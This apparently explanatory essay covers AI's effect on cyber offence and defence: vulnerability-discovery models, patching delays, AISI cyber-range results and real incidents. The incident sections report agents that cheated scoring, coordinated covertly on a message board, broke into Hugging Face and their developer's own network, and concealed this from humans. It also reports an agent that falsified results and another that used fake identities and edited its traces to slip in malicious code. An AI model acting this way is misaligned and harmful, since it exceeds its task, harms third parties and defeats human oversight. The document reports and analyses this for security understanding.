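A defender can sometimes gain when both sides spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the relative ease of attack and defence changes as both sides' investment grows. It compares investing in defence to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker can go round it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful.

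In their model of zero-days, a system has *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, with neither number above *N*. If their finds are independent, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

vulnerabilities that the defender has missed. Take a system with ten vulnerabilities. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, it has 2.5. If each finds nine, it is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, because extra investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

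Anderson's figures give the same pattern if Paddy and Brian both get better tools that multiply their testing by the same amount:

| Testing on both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 300 times as much | 300 | 95% | 15 |
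| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

A hundredfold increase in searching helps Paddy a lot, but a thousandfold increase leaves him with less than a one-in-twenty chance of having any bug to himself. So Anderson could be right about 2001 but wrong about a world with far more searching. The point at which more searching starts to hurt Paddy depends on how many bugs there are and how hard they are to find, which nobody knows for real software.

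Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast their result with Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that defenders seldom find the flaws that attackers know about. If he is right, more searching by both sides mostly helps attackers. They accept this at low levels of investment, and note that RAND's data supports Rescorla's claim that the two sides seldom find the same flaws. But they disagree with him about what happens with much more searching, because a finite list of flaws must eventually run short.

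*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) bases its result on the premises that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed and that an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws. Real systems change, and every update can add vulnerabilities, so the defender gains an advantage only by finding them faster than programmers introduce them. The paper's model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, omitting the time needed to write and install a patch.

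AI could help the defender by making attackers and defenders more likely to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that the flaws found by different highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by different people. The code review test in the previous section gives some support for this, as OpenAI's newer model missed only four of the vulnerabilities its predecessor had found.

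But that is also a reason to be cautious about attackers who have better models than the defenders. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in important software that thousands of its developers had missed. In practice, *N* is the number of flaws that somebody can find with the tools available at the time. Defenders might fix every flaw that this year's models can find and still be vulnerable to attacks using next year's. If a hostile AI were far more capable than every model available to defenders, they might learn very little from their own searches about what it could find.

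### What AI has done for defenders so far

Attackers and defenders can use the same models to find bugs, and software makers have done so on a very large scale. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Microsoft fixed about 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, 620 in August, 972 in September, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of around 100 patches a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits advances in AI for the increase. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities. The security technologist Bruce Schneier notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) that Mozilla has fixed them and that no attacker will be able to use them again.

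These numbers alone can't settle whether vulnerabilities are dense. A large number of finds might mean that Microsoft is using up a limited supply, or that the supply is enormous. A sustained fall in new finds while the search tools keep improving would help. Schneier predicted in September, on Schneier on Security, that the number would keep rising as AI improved and then fall as the models ran out of vulnerabilities to find, though he said that nobody knew how high it would go or when it would start to fall. It is too early to check this prediction. Krebs's figures show a drop in November, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) reports a new record for the same month.

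Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the hacking abilities of AI models and has since co-founded a security company, thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. He told ChinaTalk, a technology policy podcast, that defenders have fixed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities with AI's help, while attackers mostly deceive people into letting them in or exploit bugs that are already public, and seldom use AI to find zero-days. He also says software makers have an advantage because they can run every available tool on their code before they release it, so an attacker has to find something those tools missed.

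Figures on known attacks fit his account. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that software makers and researchers had catalogued some 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, while the US government had added only 217 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, about one for every 440. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security firm Tenable, told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was making "larger haystacks" without finding more needles. The government's list is incomplete, because it leaves out vulnerabilities used only in attacks that nobody noticed.

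Still, this reflects what attackers have needed more than what they could do. A criminal who can trick an employee into giving up a password has no reason to pay for a zero-day. Saxe thinks criminal groups adopt new technology at their own pace, like other businesses, and warns that a large increase in damage could still come, though there hasn't been one so far. An AI trying to defeat human security could also deceive people and use publicly known bugs, and both routes would stay open even if every unknown flaw were fixed.

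### Patches that arrive late or never

A patch can increase the risk to machines that don't have it yet. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the patch repairs, and build an exploit for machines that still run the old version. AI is good at this, and Schneier concludes in his September post on Schneier on Security that the time available to install a patch has shrunk to "immediately". *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which he wrote in 2025 with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, argues that people can no longer assume they will have time to patch after a vulnerability becomes known.

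Most organisations are much slower. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

When customers take months to install patches, installing them faster can help far more than finding flaws faster. The average number of open flaws in a system equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. Suppose that updates to a product introduce 1,000 vulnerabilities a year and its maker finds and fixes each within a week, on average. If customers installed every fix at once, about 19 flaws would be open at any time. If they took another three months, a typical customer would have about 270 open flaws, and about 250 of them would already have a public patch for attackers to study. Even perfect bug-finding by the maker would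 remove only the other 19 or so.

Some delays are much longer than three months. Ballot scanners used in 21 states have a flaw that lets someone recover the order in which people voted. The flaw had been public for nearly four years when a researcher exploited it in 2026, using an AI coding agent and public records from Georgia's May primary. Microsoft's Secure Boot, a feature meant to stop malicious software from loading before the operating system, was easy to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. Schneier on Security relays the explanation that Microsoft had failed to withdraw its approval from old components known to be defective. In both cases somebody already knew about the flaw, so better bug-finding wouldn't have helped.

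Old equipment may be impossible to patch. Krebs on Security reports that Lee Neely of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advises people whose Apple devices can't run the current software to set a date for replacing them. Replacement is harder for a hospital with an expensive scanner or a factory that runs around the clock. Defenders also differ enormously in what they can afford, and an attacker who doesn't care which target it breaks into will choose a poorly defended one, such as a hospital. Saxe contrasts banks that have hundreds of security staff with regional hospital networks that might have two IT workers, one of whom has picked up some security.

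In *The Coming Hackastrophe*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expects a period, perhaps of a few years, in which attackers can easily hack most software. He argues that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but companies were in too much of a hurry to do it. Most software survived because finding and exploiting its flaws took people a lot of work, and AI removes that protection. Security experts have told Hanson that holes in insecure software are much easier to find than to patch. Companies will rewrite their software with AI's help, but he thinks this will be slow, partly because there is little secure code for the AI to learn from.

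Hanson and Saxe disagree less than it might seem. Saxe says AI favours defence "in the limit", once defenders are making full use of it, but that getting there will be slow and difficult. Hanson is mostly describing the time before that. The thousands of fixes from Microsoft and Mozilla count somewhat against Hanson's claim that patching flaws is much harder than finding them, at least for large companies that control their own code. His forecast seems more plausible for small software makers and the many organisations that run old products.

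Schneier, Adkins and Evron suggest that organisations could shorten the delay by using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities in the software they run, without waiting for the company that made it. They call the idea speculative. A patch from someone other than the maker might be wrong or break something else, and it is unclear who would be responsible if it did. It would also mean letting AI agents rewrite software that an organisation depends on, which is a poor defence if those agents are the threat.

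### What proof and disconnection can guarantee

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program has no bugs of a certain kind. In *formal verification*, they write an exact specification of what the program must and must not do, then construct a proof, which a computer checks, that the code meets the specification for every possible input. If the specification forbids one user from reading another's files and the proof's assumptions hold, no input will make the program allow this.

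Proving code correct is the strictest form of Anderson's small security-critical part, and program size has been the main obstacle. In 2009 the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all the others may do), completed a proof covering roughly 10,000 lines of code. Windows 2000 had about 35 million lines, by Anderson's count. If AI makes proofs much easier to write, engineers could verify larger programs, but somebody would still have to decide what to prove.

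A proof covers only what is in the specification, and it rests on assumptions about everything outside the program. The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that uses the way processors guess which instructions to run next to extract secrets from programs whose code has no bug in the usual sense. A software proof doesn't protect against these attacks if it assumes the processor works correctly. A proof also doesn't help if an administrator gives an attacker a password, because the program is supposed to let in anyone who has it.

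An *air gap* protects a computer by physically disconnecting it from outside networks. If there really is no connection, an attacker elsewhere can't reach the machine over the internet, however many flaws it has. A reader of Overcoming Bias writes that his firm is setting aside some offline machines in case all its internet-connected computers are unusable for months.

However, people still carry files, equipment and updates to computers that are disconnected from the internet. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note. The machines it damaged were not connected to the internet, and the usual explanation is that somebody brought the program in on a removable drive. Disconnected computers also tend to miss security updates, so an attacker who reaches one may find old flaws that haven't been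 fixed.

Isolation is also a burden, and Lohn lists working in air-gapped facilities among those that strong attackers impose on defenders. Banks, hospitals and power companies can keep a few critical machines or backup copies offline, but much of their work depends on exchanging data with others. An air gap also doesn't protect against an AI that people have installed inside it. To contain an AI this way, they would have to keep it off outside networks from the start and be careful about what they took out of the isolated system, including the AI's advice.

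## What AI systems can break into under test

Plentiful vulnerabilities only help an attacker that can find them and use them to break in. To find out whether AI agents can do this, researchers often use a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network built for testing attackers. They put an agent on a machine connected to the network and give it a goal, such as taking over an administrator's account. The agent works until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit on time or tokens, and the researchers restore the network before the next run. The share of runs that reach the goal is an estimate of *p*, the chance that one attempt by that model on that network succeeds.

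Ranges are harder than the short hacking puzzles in many cyber tests because the agent has to combine many steps and keep track of what it has learned. According to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026), models that scored about 70% on security questions in the CAIBench benchmark managed only 20% to 40% in its multi-step attack and defence scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 94% on short network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the same model never succeeded on AISI's hardest range. Occasional mistakes matter much more in a long attack. A model that gets each step right 94% of the time and can't retry would complete 30 steps in a row only about 16% of the time.

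### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI built in a route to the goal. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 the following month, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

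The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Industrial control systems run physical machinery, so an attacker who takes one over may be able to interfere with that machinery as well as steal data.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones. Its builders did not plant a route to the goal.

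The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped to build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. Each model started on one machine with access to the network but no login details. Its goal was to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research area's Windows systems. AISI told the models only this goal.

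A model that fails on The Last Ones has missed a route that the testers know exists. Zero Energy had no planted route, so *p* might have been zero for every attacker. The NCSC's review had found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

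The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI spent five months building the range and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, which is a reason to be wary of expert guesses about what the next models won't be able to do. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about how the defences worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Engadget quotes AISI's view that the models' abilities "likely exceed" what the test showed, and Help Net Security adds that better supporting software, a larger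 budget or a human guiding the agent might improve the results.

### How far Zero Energy resembles a real network

Protective software ran automatically on each machine in Zero Energy, but no person or AI system watched for an intruder or responded to one. Judging by the median, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs lasted well over ten hours, which would give an alert security team a long time to notice something. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra was clearly better at breaking in. So the newer model's success on Zero Energy isn't evidence that it would be any better at hiding.

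AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. Credential Guard makes stored login secrets harder to steal, and the models' goal was to steal one, so leaving it on might have blocked some routes. The machines also lacked patches released since September. According to Diario TI, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the machines were missing Microsoft's very large September and October updates. Still, many real networks would be about as far behind, because most organisations install patches slowly.

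The models started from a better position than AISI had intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. According to Mathur, AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". The results therefore show what the models could do with a foothold in the network, but are little evidence of how often they could get one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

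This mistake weakens the result but doesn't fully explain it. The models still had no login details and had to get past the hardened systems inside. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Real-world networks contain mistakes too, and AISI missed this one in its own checks, even though specialists had designed the network with security in mind.

The network was small and had no real users, none of the cloud services that most organisations use to manage logins, and none of the old, neglected equipment that builds up in a working company. It's hard to say whether these differences helped or hindered the models. A small network is easier to explore, and an attacker who knows only older Windows systems might struggle with a cloud service. But real employees can be tricked, and old equipment is often the easiest way in. The models also had a narrow goal. They had to recover one administrator's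 password, which is far less than controlling a company's systems for months without its owners noticing.

AISI kept the internet off throughout, which probably made the task harder. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that internet access reflects the tools an attacker would have, but that AISI tightened its controls after agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these actions.

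Finally, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions, a limit that AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract. This limit matters less for whether AI could defeat human security than it does for crime. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems have already turned against people, and training to refuse attacks would not stop such systems. Safeguards that run separately from the model, such as a second system that reads its output and can stop it, might still hinder them.

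### What the NCSC concludes

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, argues in a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today and provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

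However, Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, given the level of security the NCSC commonly finds. Zero Energy may have been better protected than many of those networks. He expects such attacks to be detectable, according to Diario TI, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. He advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

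Irregular had found a more reassuring result: GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results may well be compatible, because Zero Energy, though a hardened network, had some protections turned off, old patches and a way in left open by mistake. It therefore does not prove that good security no longer works.

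Haigh's claim about some share of networks doesn't require a high chance of success against each one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets a foothold in one organisation in 20, that security staff then stop it nine times out of ten, and that it always succeeds when they don't. Its chance against any one organisation is only 0.5%. But if it tries 1,000 organisations and the outcomes are independent, it can expect about five successes and has a 99% chance of at least one.

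### Reading the scores as *p*

Three successes in ten attempts suggest that *p* is about 30%. If so, ten more independent attempts at The Last Ones would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so a model that usually fails would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Ten runs are too few to measure *p* precisely, though. The table shows which values of *p* are compatible with each result at 95% confidence, and what those values would mean for someone who could make ten independent attempts.

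| Range | Model | Successes | Compatible values of *p* | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 50% to nearly 100% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 50% to nearly 100% |
| The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 95% to nearly 100% |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 50% to nearly 100% |
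| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 76% or more | practically 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% or more | practically 100% |

The 97% figure is slightly too high because it ignores this uncertainty. If every value of *p* seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of at least one success in ten more attempts, averaged over the possible values of *p*, is about 94%.

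The improvement from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If both versions of Mythos had the same *p*, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on Zero Energy is much clearer. A model with a 76% chance of success, the lowest value compatible with GPT-6 Astra's result, would fail three times in a row only about 1% of the time.

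But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that it could never break into Zero Energy. Even 12 failures in 12 runs, the number of runs GPT-6.2 Astra had, would only rule out a success rate *p* above about 22%.

Many more runs would give a tighter limit. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) is based on 400 runs against a single target. A model failing 400 times in a row would rule out any *p* above about 0.75%. But at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 400 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $67,000.

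A score also depends on how much help the testers give. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known vulnerabilities when it had a description of each flaw, but only 7% without one. A limit on tokens can also lower the score. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy used about 73 million tokens or more. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, as it did in some of its earlier tests, the model would have succeeded in at most half of them, unless it could have succeeded with fewer tokens.

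The 97% chance also applies only to ten attempts, each on a fresh copy of The Last Ones, with nobody learning from earlier attempts.

### Three hundred servers

A range measures how often a model can break into one network. Tech Times describes a June 2026 study that tested 19 models against 300 different servers. Some models were proprietary and others open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each agent had general-purpose security tools but no information about the server it was attacking. Each server ran one vulnerable service (a program that other computers can connect to) alongside one secure service in the easier setting and three in the harder setting. The agent had to work out which service to attack and how.

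The weakest model in the study broke into 32 of the 300 servers (10.7%), and the strongest broke into 208 (69.3%). Models with better general abilities tended to be better at breaking in, which suggests that companies may make their models better attackers without meaning to.

The 69.3% is an average over many targets, so we can't use it to predict what repeated attempts would achieve. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts at each server would break into about 97% of them. But if success depended entirely on the server, more attempts would add none to the 208 already broken into.

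Even the weakest model broke into 32 servers, which is enough for an attacker who will take any target. Such attacks can also cost little. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* cites a system called RapidPen that succeeded 60% of the time on a set of practice targets, at 30 to 60 cents per run.

These rates would be lower on the open internet, because every server in the study had a vulnerable service. Some real servers have no flaw the agent could find, and others have monitoring, limits on repeated requests, or staff who respond to an attack. An agent that breaks in may also gain very little. The study didn't test whether agents could stay hidden, move on to other machines or take anything valuable.

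### How quickly the scores are rising

UK ministers wrote to businesses on 15 April 2026 with a warning based on AISI's tests. They said the cyber abilities of the best models were doubling roughly every four months, compared with every eight months earlier (Eastern Eye, *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*). AISI measures these abilities by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete.

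If a model can complete one-hour tasks today, models a year from now would be able to complete tasks of just under three hours if that length doubles every eight months, and eight-hour tasks if it doubles every four. Reaching the 20 hours of The Last Ones would take almost three years at the slower rate and about 17 months at the faster one.

Success against a particular target can change much more suddenly. Diario TI dates GPT-5.6 Sol to July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra to mid-November. In about four months, the time one doubling takes at the faster rate, the results on Zero Energy went from all failures to all successes. This can happen when an attack has many steps, because a model must be fairly reliable at every step before it succeeds even occasionally. A defender who watches only the success rate may get very little warning.

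The trend is less informative about the years ahead, because the change of pace ministers described was measured over a short period and nobody knows how long it will last. The trend also reflects success on tests that mostly have no defenders, so we can't use it to judge how fast the danger to a well-staffed organisation is growing.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use their models and close accounts. An attacker who runs their own copy of an open-weight model avoids these controls and can remove the model's safeguards. The abilities of open-weight models are therefore a better guide to what an attacker could do when no company can intervene.

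In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed one of the strongest, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete, working exploit. The model doesn't have to find the flaw itself, but the benchmark is a good test of the danger to organisations that patch slowly.

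AISI estimated that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models should match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. Haigh also expects models with similar abilities to become openly available during 2027. These dates are rough, because two models are a small sample and their makers could stop releasing models openly. But an organisation that takes three months to install a patch would have to start changing its habits soon to be ready by then.

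## What AI agents have done to real systems

In July 2026, a group of about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test. Because so many agents took part, this is the closest case so far to the many hackers working in parallel that Karnofsky imagines. Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, Hugging Face had monitoring and staff who could respond.

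### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on such tasks. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that later did most of the damage. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

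Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Some tasks were impossible because the vulnerability named did not allow an attack. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software. More than 50 agents found this message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

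Most of the messages were about cheating. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scoring program to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained a flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

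On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. The next day the agents used two zero-days to get past the company's defences and ran their own commands on its servers. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also took a limited amount of private data.

Early that day, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of every coordinator the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, about two days after the break-in.

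Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, which it says would normally take days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked this work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

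When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI hadn't noticed that its agents were responsible. From 13 to 19 July, the agents moved through OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting the test down. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack a day later, nine days after they had broken in.

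OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. An agent left the first message of this kind during training in May, and an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. But the managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs and notes that the agents reached other companies' systems too.

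### What the agents gained by working together

The formula for repeated attempts treats each attempt as independent, but the message board made the attempts depend on one another, mostly to the attackers' advantage. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face and another had reproduced it, hundreds more could start from that point. When an agent's run ended, its discoveries stayed on the board, so the group kept its progress from one stage of the attack to the next.

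The agents also divided the work. One agent, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents sought out others with little of their budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. When an experiment failed, the group lost one nearly finished run, and the other agents learned from the result.

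Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time, but they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents duplicated one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' progress. By 13 July the group still hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring program, which was its goal. The 700 agents were therefore not equivalent to 700 skilled people.

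The attack is evidence about whether AIs would coordinate against people. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, thought the creepiest part of the reports was that not one model had told the humans. The result does not support Kraus's suggestion that some AIs might side with humanity. But most of these agents were copies of one model under the same test conditions, and agents from different companies working for different people might behave less uniformly.

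The record of all this is good but incomplete. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removal. In at least 96 of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified results. The falsifications the investigators saw were all small tests meant to deceive the scoring program. More thorough ones would have been harder to spot.

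### Three breaches that went unnoticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment.

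| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4, all against the same company | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | The model recognised that the company was real but did not stop on that account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 real systems, which ran malicious code that the model had published; one belonged to a security company, whose credentials it then used to get further in | The site hosting the code removed it automatically after about an hour |
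| An unreleased research model | 1 | One company's online application, after the model had scanned about 9,000 targets | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The agents in these runs worked separately and needed only basic techniques to get in. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the incidents until 24 July. By the end of July it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

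Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate gives some idea of how often a test like this went wrong, but it isn't *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic wasn't asking its models to break into real companies, and nearly all the runs involved no such attack. An attacker who deliberately pointed the same models at real companies would presumably succeed much more often.

### The code that a maintainer refused

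AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had given seven models a hacking challenge, in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the challenge and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

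That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents in other runs found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them, similar to what happened on a larger scale on OpenAI's message board.

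AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting harm, but AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert. A different maintainer, or the same one on a busier day, might have let the code through.

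In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the challenge had no legitimate solution. Impossible tasks also led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. This may explain why agents left the test, but what they did afterwards still shows what they were able to do.

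### Attacks that people directed

Spies and criminals also use agents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into only a few of their targets. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, closed the accounts over the following ten days and warned the victims. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The model's output sometimes exaggerated its results or included login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check it.

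Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan's government for four days in July 2026. Dream, the Israeli company that uncovered the operation, said the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records (*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* adds that the records came from the justice ministry and that the agents also probed the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. Dream described a team of agents working together but hasn't said how many there were.

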